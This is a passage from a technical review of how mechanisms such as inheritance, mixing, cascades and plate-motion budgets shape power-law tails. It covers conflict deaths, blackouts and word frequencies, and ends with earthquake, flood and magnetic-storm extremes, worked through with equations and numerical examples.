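$$\Pr(D \ge d) = \Pr\left(X \ge (d/c)^{1/\delta}\right) \propto d^{-(\alpha-1)/\delta}$$

$$\alpha_D = 1 + \frac{\alpha-1}{\delta}$$

If damage is proportional to size, δ is 1 and the exponent carries over unchanged. In the fusion–fission model, for example, an attack's death toll is proportional to the size of the group behind it. The exponent also stays the same if the share destroyed varies at random, as long as the share does not depend on size. With α = 2.37, halving every share makes large losses about 2.6 times rarer but does not change the exponent.

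The exponent α changes if large places are hit more often. It falls by one if the chance of being struck is proportional to population.

The idea that civil wars inherit their sizes from national populations has little support, since Clauset, Walter and colleagues found no significant correlation between a country's population and deaths in the first year of war.

### Blackouts and city sizes

Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, argued that electricity blackouts inherit their heavy-tailed sizes from city populations. US blackouts from 2002 to 2018 had α = 2.31 above 140,000 customers affected, and US cities in the 2000 census had α = 2.37 above 52,500 inhabitants. The two estimates agree within their standard errors of 0.08.

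The earlier explanation was a critical cascade. In *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) argue that companies load a grid more heavily when it has spare capacity and few blackouts, until overloading causes many blackouts, which prompt upgrades. The load therefore settles near the critical point, where a branching process gives α = 1.5 for the number of failed components. They list exponents from 1.3 to 2.0 for blackouts in five countries and regions, but these mostly measure energy or power lost, so they are hard to compare with exponents for the number of customers affected.

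The inheritance model also has cascades, but they do not set the exponent:

1. Each city needs power in proportion to its population. Generation costs rise faster than output, so the operator spreads generation among the cities as evenly as the lines allow.
2. One line fails at random. Its power shifts to other lines, and those pushed over their limits fail too.
3. If the grid breaks apart, the part with the largest city usually generates too little for its needs, and some customers lose power.

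When one city is much larger than all the others, the shortage is

$$S = \lambda\,\frac{n-a}{n}\,y$$

where $y$ is the demand of the largest city, $n$ is the number of cities, $a$ is the number in its part of the grid (including itself), and λ measures how heavily the operator loads the lines. In a six-city grid with λ = 0.9, losing contact with two cities costs the large one 30 percent of its demand. The cascade determines the fraction, while the power law comes from $y$.

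Nesti and colleagues tested this in simulated grids of 10,000 nodes. With power-law city sizes, α for blackouts was between 2.3 and 2.6. When they drew city sizes from a uniform distribution instead, α rose to between 5.3 and 5.8, and they saw no sign of a heavy tail. This is good evidence that city sizes control the tail in the model.

The evidence from a real grid layout is weaker. In simulations of the German transmission grid, about 90 percent of blackouts involved a single break in the network even under heavy load, which fits the model better than a long chain of small failures would. But the blackout sizes did not follow a power law. Nesti and colleagues attribute this to the grid's small size (585 nodes) and to real city sizes staying the same from one blackout to the next. In their other simulations, fixed city sizes gave the right exponent only in networks of about 10,000 nodes.

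Another possible reason is that several nodes may serve one large city, so the demand at a node can have a much thinner tail than city sizes do. In their data, the exponent was 2.29 for German cities, 3.35 for administrative districts and 4.77 for the populations served by individual grid nodes, although the last estimate has a standard error of 1.07.

*Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks* (Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to road traffic and processing networks, and to costs that are not proportional to the shortage. If the cost of a blackout grows as the square of the power lost, city sizes with an exponent of 2.37 lead to costs with an exponent of 1.69 and an infinite mean.

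The two explanations also imply different effects from upgrades. In the inheritance model, reducing λ from 0.9 to 0.7 makes large blackouts about 29 percent rarer, not counting the effect of any change in which lines fail, and the exponent stays the same. Dobson and colleagues expect the grid to drift back towards the critical point after an upgrade, and warn that suppressing small blackouts could eventually make large ones more frequent.

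### The largest possible blackout

If blackouts are critical cascades, the power law extends almost to the failure of every component, so the largest blackout covers the whole grid. In some cascade models, such a collapse is more likely than it would be under a power law. In *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020) found that the rules for overloaded lines can produce two separate peaks in the distribution of blackout sizes, one at very small blackouts and one at blackouts that take down a substantial fraction of the grid. Extrapolating from the small blackouts would then miss the second peak.

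Blackouts have exceeded the inheritance formula's upper limit, which is the demand of the largest city. The blackout of August 2003 cut off 50 million people in eight US states and two Canadian provinces, while New York, the largest city affected, had about 8 million. The formula applies only when one city is much larger than the rest, which isn't true of the north-eastern United States. When many cities lose power together, the limit is the demand of the whole grid, as it is for a cascade.

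For a hazard that strikes one city at a time, the limit is much firmer. Under the power law fitted to US cities, about 1 in 1,300 cities above the fit's threshold would have more than 10 million people, but no US city is that large. An analyst can avoid extrapolating city sizes by using a list of actual cities and estimating, for each, the chance of a strike and the share it would destroy. The list needs updating because the limit rises as cities grow.

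Neither explanation gives a limit for how long a blackout can last, so Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, had to assume one. They measure size in minutes without power per customer served and set the maximum at 43,830, equivalent to every customer losing power for a month. The worst event in their data from five US utilities averaged 820 minutes without power per customer. They extended the power law from there to the assumed maximum because they thought it unlikely that the worst possible blackout had already happened.

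Hartmann, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems*, list city sizes among several proposed explanations for power laws in outage data and conclude that none is yet complete. They also cite a test in which highly optimized tolerance matched outage sizes in the western United States when size was measured by power lost, but not when it was measured by customers affected.

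### Mixing groups with different averages

Suppose the sizes of each armed group's attacks, measured from the threshold, follow an exponential distribution with rate $r$. A group's average attack then has size $1/r$. Let $r$ vary across attacks according to a gamma distribution with shape $k$ and a second parameter $b$:

$$f(r) = \frac{b^k}{\Gamma(k)}\,r^{k-1}e^{-br}$$

The chance that an attack from the combined list is at least $x$ above the threshold is

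$$P(x) = \int_0^\infty e^{-rx} f(r)\,dr = \left(\frac{b}{b+x}\right)^k = \left(1+\frac{x}{b}\right)^{-k}$$

The combined distribution has a heavy tail even though each group's distribution has a thin one. It is a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1/k, and its tail approaches a power law with α = k + 1. The terrorism exponent of 2.4 would require k = 1.4.

The heavy tail comes from the groups' averages. A gamma distribution allows rates very close to zero, so the average size $1/r$ has a power-law tail with the same α. Powers and Xu (2025), in *Assessing Risk Heterogeneity through Heavy-Tailed Frequency and Severity Mixtures*, prove that under mild conditions a mixture of exponentials has a power-law tail only if the distribution of averages falls no faster than some power law. Explaining heavy-tailed attack sizes by mixing therefore requires explaining why the groups differ so much.

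An example in their introduction gets this wrong. They describe an insurer whose policyholders have exponentially distributed average claims and conclude that all the claims together follow a power law with α = 2, which their own theorem rules out. The conclusion would be right if the rates were exponentially distributed. About 1 claim in 100 would then be more than 100 times the overall scale, compared with about 1 in 85 million when the averages are exponentially distributed.

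A mixture can still resemble a power law over the range of sizes in a typical record. Suppose 96 percent of attacks come from groups that kill an average of 10 people per attack, 3.8 percent from groups that average 100 and 0.15 percent from one group that averages 1,000. The table compares this mixture with a power law that matches it at 10 deaths.

| Deaths in one attack | Chance under the mixture | Chance under a power law with α = 2.4 |
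|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 2.6 | 1 in 2.6 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 65 | 1 in 65 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 10,000 or more | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 41,000 |

Mixing just three kinds of group can produce event sizes that look like a power law up to 1,000 deaths. A straight line on a log-log plot is therefore not enough to show that small and large events come from the same process, which is what Tkacova and colleagues infer from the power law in Colombia.

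The tail of this mixture also depends on a single group. If that group disbands, the share of attacks with ten or more deaths barely changes, but the chance that an attack kills at least 1,000 falls from 1 in 1,800 to about 1 in 580,000. A new group of the same kind would reverse the change. Neither event would be visible in the many small attacks that make up most of the record, so a forecaster would need to track the groups themselves.

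The mixing variable can also be a measured quantity, such as outage size. *Typical models of the distribution system restoration process* (2026) treats the time needed to restore power as log-normal for outages of a given size, with a median that rises with size. Combining outages of all sizes then produces the heavy tail in the data.

### Hidden variables and Zipf's law

Under Zipf's law, the second most common word in a text appears half as often as the first, the third most common appears a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies then follow a power law with α = 2. They are not event sizes, but the same question about interaction arises. *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010) argues that Zipf's law is, in a precise sense, a signature of a critical point.

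Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta (2013), in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*, showed that a hidden variable can produce Zipf's law without tuning the system to a critical point. In their simplest model, 100 switches turn on or off without affecting one another, but they share a bias that changes from one observation to the next. The frequencies of the on-off patterns followed Zipf's law when the bias varied widely, but not when it hardly varied. The mechanism requires many observed parts and a hidden variable that varies widely.

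Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016), in *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, tested the idea on words by separating them by part of speech. There are few conjunctions, which are used often, and many nouns, most of which are rare. All the words together follow Zipf's law, but most parts of speech alone do not. Differences between the averages for the parts of speech account for 58 percent of the variance in the logarithm of word frequency.

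The same comparison is possible for terrorism. If differences between organizations caused the worldwide tail, each organization should have a much thinner tail. But when Spagat and colleagues fitted the event sizes of 60 terrorist organizations separately, the exponents clustered around 2.5, close to the worldwide value. Differences between organizations are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though a mixture of weapons and targets within each organization could still explain the tail.

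### How recording changes the tail

Researchers also affect the tail when they decide what counts as one event. *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils* observes that the choice of distribution for a hazard often depends on how the discipline defines and counts events.

Ahmad and Dobson combine power outages that overlap in time, but when checking for overlap they treat each outage as lasting at most three hours. Without this cap, a few slow repairs would join unrelated outages into one enormous event. Conflict researchers face the same problem. When *Emergent regularities and scaling in armed conflict data* raises its limits for linking African battles from 140 kilometres and 128 days to more than 1,000 kilometres and 512 days, a few conflicts span the whole continent and the entire record.

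Grouping events by distance and time can also fail to separate conflicts that overlap. *Discovering the mesoscale for chains of conflict* (2022) instead groups events that show statistical signs of a causal connection, repeats this with many random divisions of the map, and estimates the probability that any two events belong together. In Nigeria, the resulting clusters broadly match conflicts involving different actors, such as Boko Haram and the Fulani militia, even though their territories overlap.

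Merging incidents can leave the exponent unchanged. If each entry combines ten independent attacks from a power law, a very large entry nearly always contains one very large attack, so the number of very large entries stays about the same. The exponent can fall when the number of incidents per entry varies widely, as it did when Spagat and colleagues added up events into whole wars. Splitting incidents can remove the largest events. If a database divided the Tikrit massacre, which killed about 1,700 people, evenly into three daily entries, each entry would show fewer than 600 deaths.

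Rounding mostly affects the threshold. Suppose 994 attacks follow a power law with α = 2.4 above ten deaths, and officials report every toll between 75 and 150 as 100. The number of attacks with at least 100 deaths rises from about 40 to 59, with 37 recorded as exactly 100. An analyst who sets the threshold at 100 would estimate α = 3.4, and the estimated chance of at least one attack the size of 9/11 would drop from 32 percent to about 2 percent. A test of fit would detect rounding this crude. Milder rounding, such as the midpoints that Nesti and colleagues used when a blackout report gave only a range, is harder to detect, especially with few events in the tail.

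## How the mechanisms can be told apart

Four of the mechanisms can produce an exponent of exactly 2.5. The basic fusion–fission model, in which armed groups merge and break up, does so, as does the model of a forest whose owner builds roads where lightning is common. Terrorist plots produce it if the police eliminate them 1.5 times as fast as their potential toll grows. A mixture of groups with thin-tailed attacks approaches it if the gamma distribution of their rates has a shape parameter of 1.5. All four give the same curve over the sizes where they all follow the power law, so an analyst needs evidence other than event sizes to tell them apart.

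### Simon and Mandelbrot

An early dispute of this kind was about word frequencies. In 1955 the social scientist Herbert Simon pointed out that similar curves describe word frequencies, scientists' output of papers, city populations, incomes and the number of species in a genus. In his abstract, which the Language Log post *The long tail of religious studies?* reprints, he conjectures that these things could share only the structure of the underlying chance process, not their causes.

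Simon's model builds a text one word at a time. With probability $a$ the next word is new. Otherwise the writer repeats a word picked at random from the text so far, so a word already used 50 times is 50 times as likely to come next as one used once. On average, a word that first appeared at position $\tau$ has appeared roughly $(t/\tau)^{1-a}$ times by position $t$. New words arrive at a steady rate, so the share of words used at least $x$ times is about $x^{-1/(1-a)}$, which gives

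$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{1}{1-a}$$

If one word in ten is new, α is 2.1, close to the value of 2 in Zipf's law.

The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had already derived a power law for words from efficiency. Mitzenmacher (2001), in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, sets out the argument. Let $C_j$ be the cost of sending the $j$th cheapest word, roughly its length in letters. The language that carries the most information per unit of cost uses that word with probability

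$$p_j \propto 2^{-H C_j/C}$$

where $H$ is the average information per word in bits and $C$ is the average cost. An alphabet of $d$ letters allows $d$ words of one letter, $d^2$ of two letters and so on, so cost rises only as the logarithm of $j$. The probability therefore falls as a power of $j$.

Simon's account explains word frequencies by writers repeating words they have already used, while Mandelbrot's explains them by the efficiency of language. If Simon was right, the most common words in a text should mostly be ones that appeared early in it, whereas Mandelbrot's account predicts that they should be the ones that take the least effort to produce.

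The two men argued mainly about the mathematics. Mandelbrot published a critique in 1959, and Simon replied in 1960. In 1961 Mandelbrot published a "Final Note" and then a "Post Scriptum" to it, and Simon replied to each. One disagreement was over exponents below 2, which the formula above cannot produce. Mandelbrot eventually wrote that his objections held whether the exponent was above or below 2. The abstract of his last contribution, Mandelbrot (1961), begins "My criticism has not changed", and Simon called the objections in that paper invalid. According to Mitzenmacher, economists have sided with Simon.

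### How a small change alters the tail

Mitzenmacher looked into this history because computer scientists were arguing over whether file sizes follow a power law or a log-normal. He found that nearly identical processes lead to both. One of his examples comes from the economist David Champernowne's 1953 model of incomes. At each step a person's income doubles with probability 1/3 or halves with probability 2/3, but it cannot fall below a minimum $m$. In the long run, the share of people with at least $x$ is $m/x$, a power law with α = 2.

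Without the minimum, the same doublings and halvings produce a log-normal distribution. If everyone starts at $m$, about 1 person in 145,000 has at least 1,024 times $m$ after 100 steps, compared with 1 in 1,024 when there is a minimum. High incomes grow and shrink in the same way in both versions. The tails differ because the minimum stops people from falling too far to rise again.

The tail of the conflict-size distribution could similarly depend partly on whether the smallest conflicts die out or persist. An insurgency that shrinks to a small core and later revives resembles an income that cannot fall below a minimum. Databases record the least about these small conflicts.

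Mitzenmacher's other small change is to let growth last for a random time, as in the model of random stopping. Since two separate changes turn a log-normal into a power law, he suggested that power laws may be the more robust choice. But equally small changes, such as a ceiling on growth or a stopping rate that rises with age, lead away from the power law. Mitzenmacher also doubted that a definitive answer was possible for quantities like file sizes, because slightly different assumptions may hold in situations that look alike.

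### From models to validation

In *The Future of Power Law Research*, Mitzenmacher (2005) complained that his field had "perhaps far too many models" and had done almost nothing to check them. He divided research into five stages: observing a power law, interpreting it, modelling it, validating the model and using the model to control the system. Most work stopped at modelling. He wanted every new model to come with a proposed test, even if its inventors did not gather the data themselves.

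He mainly proposed following a system over time and checking whether each step matches the model. He also valued work that rules models out. Some researchers had mapped the internet by tracing the routes of data packets from a few starting points, and found that the number of links per machine followed a power law. Others then showed that this method produces a power law even in a random network where every machine has the same number of links, because it reveals more of the links near the starting points.

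Incomplete reporting could distort conflict data in a similar way. If an attack's chance of entering a database rose with the square root of its death toll, a true exponent of 2.9 would appear as 2.4.

### Similar curves and universal laws

In 2005, the historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller criticised researchers who took power laws in many kinds of network as evidence of one universal architecture. She argued that power laws are easy to generate in many ways, and that the structure behind each one depends on the particular system.

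Later tests cast doubt on the power laws themselves. Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* (2018) reports that Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset analyzed nearly 1,000 networks. Only about 4 percent passed the strictest tests, and the tests rejected a power law for 67 percent. A reply, Complexity Digest's *Love is All You Need* (2018), disputed the merits of the analysis and called it a "fruitless search".

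Keller's criticism also applies to research on conflict. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti found exponents between about 1.5 and 1.8 for deaths in wars, earthquakes, storms, wildfires and accidents, and suggested that similar mechanisms might be responsible. Their own figures weaken this suggestion, because they give an exponent of about 2 for the energy earthquakes release but 1.51 for the deaths they cause. The exponent for deaths also depends on where people live and how they build, so its closeness to the exponent for wars is little evidence of how either kind of event grows.

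Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter proposed a stricter standard in *Science* in 2012, requiring a reported power law to have both statistical support and a mechanism backed by evidence. As a rule of thumb, a plot of the data on logarithmic axes should be roughly straight over at least two orders of magnitude in both size and frequency. They rated the relation between body size and metabolism highest, which has a theory behind it and holds from bacteria to whales.

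Neither conflict record meets the rule of thumb comfortably. The 51 largest interstate wars span more than three orders of magnitude in size but fewer than two in frequency, because the lowest possible frequency in a sample of 51 is 1 in 51. The terrorism record spans a wide enough range of frequencies, but without 9/11 its tail runs only from 10 deaths to about 500.

Stumpf and Porter also argued that power laws should be common for no special reason, because sums of many heavy-tailed quantities tend towards a distribution with a power-law tail. This is true only if the quantities have infinite variance and tails that are already close to a power law. Log-normal quantities have finite variance, so their sums tend towards a normal distribution.

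### Observations that separate the mechanisms

Death counts over the course of a conflict allow the kind of test that Mitzenmacher proposed. The escalation model has passed one such test for civil wars, since yearly deaths rise and fall by large factors and these changes reproduce the distribution of war sizes. In the model of African conflicts by Lee and colleagues, each conflict has its own intensity, which is fixed from the start. They suggest that a conflict's final size might be predictable at its onset. If escalation is random, early death rates should become less predictive with each year that passes. Monthly counts from many wars could show which model is more accurate.

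The relation between size and duration is another test. If deaths grow tenfold each year, a two-year conflict is ten times as large as a one-year conflict, and a four-year conflict is a hundred times as large as a two-year one. In the African data, however, doubling the duration multiplies deaths by between five and six whether the conflict is short or long. A constant stopping rate also implies exponentially distributed durations, but the African durations have a power-law tail. Mixing conflicts with different stopping rates could produce such a tail, so the data rule out only the version in which all conflicts share one growth rate and one stopping rate.

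Comparing several exponents from the same conflicts tests a mechanism more strictly than comparing one. In a branching process at its critical point, each round contains one event on average, but the share of cascades that survive for $t$ rounds falls as $1/t$. In the surviving cascades, the number of events in the latest round must therefore grow in proportion to $t$, and the total number of events as $t^2$. This fixes three numbers. The next table compares them with the measurements that Lee and colleagues report, with each battle report counted as one event.

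| Quantity | Critical branching process | African battles (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for duration | 2 | 2.44 (2.26–2.67) |
| Exponent for number of events | 1.5 | 1.96 (1.91–2.02) |
| Power of duration by which events grow | 2 | 2.0 (1.7–2.5) |

Only the last of the three measurements agrees with the simplest critical cascade, so that model does not describe these conflicts well. The mismatch does not conclusively rule it out, because the researchers' rule for joining battles into one conflict affects all three measurements. Lee and colleagues also conclude that forest-fire models match neither the exponents they found nor the full set of features in the data. They think any model based on self-organized criticality would have to allow for large differences between places and periods.

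To support the fusion–fission model, an analyst would have to show, with data on the groups themselves, that the sizes of armed units in a conflict follow a power law with an exponent near 2.5, that units merge at a rate proportional to their size, and that deaths per attack rise in proportion to unit size. So far the closest evidence concerns online groups of supporters.

Mechanisms also differ in how the tail should respond when conditions change. Suppose a government doubles the rate at which it breaks up plots. In the planning model, α rises from 2.4 to 3.8, and out of 994 attacks with at least ten deaths, the number with at least 100 falls from about 40 to fewer than 2. In the fusion–fission model, doubling the breakup probability from 0.01 to 0.02 leaves the exponent unchanged and reduces the number of attacks with at least 100 deaths by only about 2 percent, if each fighter accounts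 for one death. A record of a few hundred attacks before and after such a change would be enough to distinguish these predictions. A suitable change is hard to find because governments usually step up policing when attacks are already getting worse.

The following table sets the main mechanisms side by side.

| Mechanism | Predicted α | Extra prediction | Implied cutoff | Tested in conflict data? |
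|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, random stopping | Any value above 1, set by the two rates | Constant stopping rate; size rises exponentially with duration | None, unless growth meets a ceiling | Yes; the simplest version fails in African conflicts |
| Yearly escalation | Roughly 1.4 to 1.9 for interstate wars, depending on the version | Large rises and falls in yearly deaths | None in the model | Yes for civil wars; too few interstate wars |
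| Planning and policing | Any value above 1 | Deadlier attacks take longer to plan | Set by weapon, target or resources | No; only examples |
| Fusion–fission | 2.5, or 1.5 to 3.5 with adjustable merging | Group sizes follow the same curve | Set by breakup rate and total strength | Not in armed groups; some support online |
| Critical cascade | 1.5 | Duration has an exponent of 2; events grow as duration squared | Grows with the system | Partly; one of three numbers fits African battles |
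| Spread along a network | 1.58, with rates estimated from African data | Links between deaths, duration and area | Coasts and borders | Partly, on the conflicts used to build it |
| Highly optimized tolerance | 2.5 in the forest example | Largest losses where protection is thinnest | Largest unprotected area | No |
| Inherited size | Same as the places struck, if losses are proportional | Losses rise with the size of the place | Largest place, if events strike one at a time | Little support in civil wars |
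| Mixture of groups | Any value above 1 | Each group's own attacks have a thin tail | Set by the deadliest group | Yes; 60 terrorist organizations contradict it |

### Attacks and wars

Terrorist attacks have α near 2.4, and interstate wars have α near 1.5. Different mechanisms could explain this, since a critical cascade gives the lower value and the basic fusion–fission model gives one close to the higher. The difference could also arise because an attack is a single event and a war is the sum of many. In the simulation by Spagat and colleagues, adding up events whose exponents were centred on 2.5 produced exponents of 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars.

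Spagat and colleagues report that this result also held when they centred the event exponents on other values. Adding up is therefore a more credible explanation for war sizes, but war sizes are poor evidence for the fusion–fission model, because their distribution would be much the same if events had a different exponent. It would be fairer to compare wars with the total deaths in each terrorist campaign. If adding up accounts for the difference, those totals should have an exponent well below 2.4. If their exponent is also near 2.4, wars and terrorism probably grow in different ways.

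### Using an untested mechanism in a forecast

Forecasters usually have to choose a curve before anyone has done these tests. The best argument for letting an untested mechanism influence the choice is that if forecasters ignore it and the data cannot distinguish the curves, the forecast depends on which curves they happened to consider.

Cosma Shalizi, who helped to fit power laws to the 24 data sets, leaves some room for this argument in *Cozy Catastrophes* (2012). He writes that if someone had a compelling outside reason to prefer a power law to a log-normal for wars, the data would neither contradict nor support that choice. An untested mechanism is hardly a compelling reason, but even a weak reason can decide the choice when the data favor neither model.

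Shalizi was answering *Rah Power Laws*, a blog post in which the economist Robin Hanson responded to Stumpf and Porter. Hanson read the same 24 fits as "resounding support" for power laws, because in most cases no rival did significantly better, and he concluded that people should worry more about very large wars, earthquakes and solar flares. Shalizi replied that for earthquakes, flares and forest fires the power law fits the data only with a cutoff, which removes the giant events Hanson had in mind. Hanson later added a note to his post accepting that cutoffs make the worst cases less likely.

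Their exchange points to the best argument against using an untested mechanism. Nearly every mechanism in the table has a cutoff, or would need one in reality, and supports a power law only below it. For an attack the size of 9/11, adding a cutoff at 1,000 deaths lowers the power law's estimate by more than switching to the log-normal does. A forecaster who accepts the mechanism without knowing its cutoff therefore replaces uncertainty about which distribution to use with a larger uncertainty about where the cutoff lies.

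The case against relying on an untested mechanism is stronger for forecasts of events far beyond the record, because the cutoff matters most there. An untested mechanism can still improve such a forecast by pointing to a measurable limit, such as the size of a crowd, which holds even if the rest of the mechanism is wrong. But a mechanism justifies giving the power law itself much more weight only if it has passed a test that rival mechanisms would probably fail. Yearly escalation comes closest to passing such a test, for civil wars. Neither the planning model nor the fusion–fission model has passed one for terrorist attacks.

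## How knowledge of the process has changed estimates for natural hazards

Seismologists, hydrologists and space physicists also extrapolate from short records of events that vary widely in size, and they know far more about what causes those events than anyone knows about what causes large terrorist attacks. Their work shows how useful it is in practice to look for a mechanism. Researchers used the measured motion of the Earth's plates to find a cutoff in earthquake size that they could not get from the earthquake record. But physical reasoning has also led researchers to set limits that were much too low.

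### The budget set by moving plates

Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, the standard description of earthquake sizes, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of seismic moment, which is the stiffness of the rock times the area of fault that slips times the distance it slips. An increase of one unit multiplies the moment by about 32. The law is therefore a power law in moment, and Corral and Serra (2019) put its α at 1.6 to 1.7 in *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution*.

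With α below 2, the mean moment would be infinite if the law had no upper end. Sornette and Sornette point out in *General theory of the modified Gutenberg-Richter law for large seismic moments* that the total over any finite period would still be finite, although seismologists often conclude that the Earth would have to release infinite energy. The total would grow as time to the power 3/2. A record a hundred times as long would contain about a thousand times as much moment, so the average yearly release would be ten times higher, and it would keep rising as the record grew longer.

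Steady plate motion can't sustain that. The moment that builds up each year along a plate boundary is

$$\dot M = \chi\,\mu\,W L\,v$$

where $v$ is the speed at which the plates slide past each other, $L$ and $W$ are the length and width of the part that locks between earthquakes, μ is the stiffness of the rock, and χ is the share of the movement that earthquakes release. In the long run, earthquakes have to release this amount and no more. Suppose the power law stops abruptly at $M_{\max}$, and $r$ earthquakes a year have a moment of at least $M_0$. Then

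$$\dot M = r M_0\,\frac{\alpha-1}{2-\alpha}\left(\frac{M_{\max}}{M_0}\right)^{2-\alpha}$$

approximately, if $M_{\max}$ is far above $M_0$. With α = 5/3, this gives

$$M_{\max} = M_0\left(\frac{\dot M}{2rM_0}\right)^3$$

Every quantity on the right side of the formula can be estimated without observing a giant earthquake. Kagan and Jackson (2011), in *Tohoku earthquake*, call this method the moment conservation principle and prefer it to fitting the tail. They give the inputs for the 3,000 km plate boundary from Japan to Kamchatka, which had 425 earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more in 34 years. The table applies the formula to that boundary. It assumes that the plates move 80 mm a year and sets the other inputs to the ends of the ranges that Kagan and Jackson consider possible.

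| Width of locked zone | Stiffness of rock | Share released in earthquakes | Implied maximum magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 30 GPa | 50% | 7.7 |
| 30 km | 30 GPa | 100% | 8.3 |
| 104 km | 49 GPa | 50% | 9.2 |
| 104 km | 49 GPa | 100% | 9.8 |

Because each input is cubed, doubling any one of them multiplies the maximum moment by eight, which raises the maximum magnitude by 0.6. This sensitivity is why published estimates have changed. In 1997 Yan Kagan used the assumptions in the second row with a smoother cutoff and got 8.5 to 8.7 for subduction zones, where one plate slides under another. In 2004 Peter Bird and Kagan got about 9.6, mostly because they changed their assumptions about the plates.

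The method still does better than the record alone. Corral and Serra fitted a tapered Pareto to 7,585 earthquakes from around the world, and the data were consistent with any cutoff from magnitude 8.6 to 10.2, a factor of about 250 in seismic moment. Corral and Serra expect this range to shrink substantially by the end of this century.

Plate motion requires the tail to fall off faster than a power law but does not fully determine its shape. Sornette and Sornette asked which frequencies are most likely when an outside constraint fixes the average. For example, if a fair die averages 4 over many throws instead of 3.5, about 25 percent of the throws will be sixes and 10 percent ones, because the constraint multiplies each probability by an exponential factor. For earthquakes, the same calculation multiplies the power-law density by $e^{-M/M_c}$. This makes earthquakes above the cutoff $M_c$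 about ten times rarer than under the pure power law, and those at least 0.6 magnitudes above it about ten thousand times rarer.

Sornette and Sornette also show that the answer depends on the measure of closeness to the original law. One alternative measure still gives a power-law tail, but with α higher by one, which makes the mean finite. The exact shape of the tail matters for the rarest events. Kagan and Jackson estimate that an earthquake of magnitude 10 or more would happen somewhere in the world about once in 475 years if the exponential factor applies to the exceedance probability, and once in 1,750 years if it applies to the density.

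### A maximum that was too low

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.1 earthquake struck off the Tohoku coast of Japan. The earthquake and its tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people. Japan's official hazard map had put the maximum magnitude for the area at about 7.7. An earthquake of that size has less than a hundredth of the seismic moment of the 2011 earthquake.

Kagan and Jackson blame a theory that each segment of a fault has its own characteristic earthquake, whose size is limited by the segment's length or by the largest event in its history. In 1980 Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori had used more physics, combining the historical record with the age of the sinking plate and the speed of the plates, but their maximum magnitude of 8.2 to 8.35 was also too low.

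Even a plain statistical fit would have been a useful warning in this case. Kagan and Jackson fitted a curve to the earthquakes along the Japan–Kamchatka boundary up to the end of 2010. The data set no upper limit on the cutoff magnitude, but they set a lower limit of about 8.2, already above the official maximum. Admitting that the record could not set an upper limit would have been better than adopting an unfounded physical one.

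The choice of region mattered, though. For the Tohoku area alone, *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts during the Tohoku Sequence* (2012) reports a statistical cutoff of magnitude 7.8 before the earthquake and 10.97 after it. One event raised the estimated cutoff more than 50,000-fold in seismic moment. The estimate from plate motion was 9.3 both times. That stability is an advantage in a forecast, but it doesn't prove that 9.3 is right. An estimate based on a wrong width for the locked zone would have been just as stable.

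Kagan and Jackson estimate that earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more recur off Tohoku every 300 to 400 years, but on one reading of the tsunami deposits, there were none between 869 and 2011. If such earthquakes strike at random, the chance of a gap that long is only 2 to 6 percent. They reply that the record of old tsunamis may be incomplete, and that an earthquake in 1611 may have been as large as the one in 2011.

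### Floods

In articles published in 1986 and 2000, the hydrologist Vít Klemeš argued that hydrologists can learn about the far tail only by studying rain, soil and rivers. An engineer designing a dam may need the size of a flood that occurs once in a thousand years, but have fifty years of measurements. The record has only a 5 percent chance of containing such a flood, so the fitted curve depends mostly on ordinary floods. These give little information about what happens when a storm stalls over soaked ground, and Klemeš argued that better curve fitting adds none.

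His objection also applies to the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). The theorem that justifies its use has conditions, and whether a river's floods meet them depends on the river.

In 2022 Bruno Merz and colleagues reviewed nine hypotheses about why some rivers have heavy-tailed floods, involving the atmosphere, the land that drains into the river and the river itself. One hypothesis is that the flow rises out of proportion to the water stored in the ground. A simple version shows why this would matter. Suppose the flow is $Q = Q_0e^{kS}$, where $S$ is the extra water in storage, and $S$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $\bar S$. Then

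$$\Pr(Q \ge q) = \left(\frac{q}{Q_0}\right)^{-1/(k\bar S)}$$

This is the same arithmetic as exponential growth that stops at a random time, with stored water in place of time. If every extra 50 mm of water doubles the flow and the average extra storage is 50 mm, α is about 2.4, even though the distribution of stored water has a thin tail. The mechanism cuts off once the ground is saturated, because nearly all further rain then runs off and the flow can no longer grow faster than the rain.

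In 2023, Hsing-Jui Wang and colleagues tested a related idea by measuring how quickly rivers across Germany fall after rain. In many rivers the flow $Q$ drops at a rate proportional to $Q^a$, and a high $a$ is a sign of a disproportionate response ($a$ is 2 in the example above). They could use this exponent to identify the rivers with heavy-tailed floods, even from short records. Conflict researchers do not yet have a quantity that they can measure in ordinary conditions and use to infer the tail. Klemeš's worry still partly applies, because a river may respond differently in a flood larger than any on record.

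### Magnetic storms

Eruptions on the Sun can cause magnetic storms on Earth strong enough to damage power grids. The Dst index measures a storm's size as the average weakening of the Earth's magnetic field at four observatories near the equator, in nanotesla (nT). The largest storm since the index began in 1957 reached 589 nT in March 1989 and blacked out Quebec. The Carrington event of 1859 probably reached about 850 nT, so estimating the chance of another one requires extrapolation.

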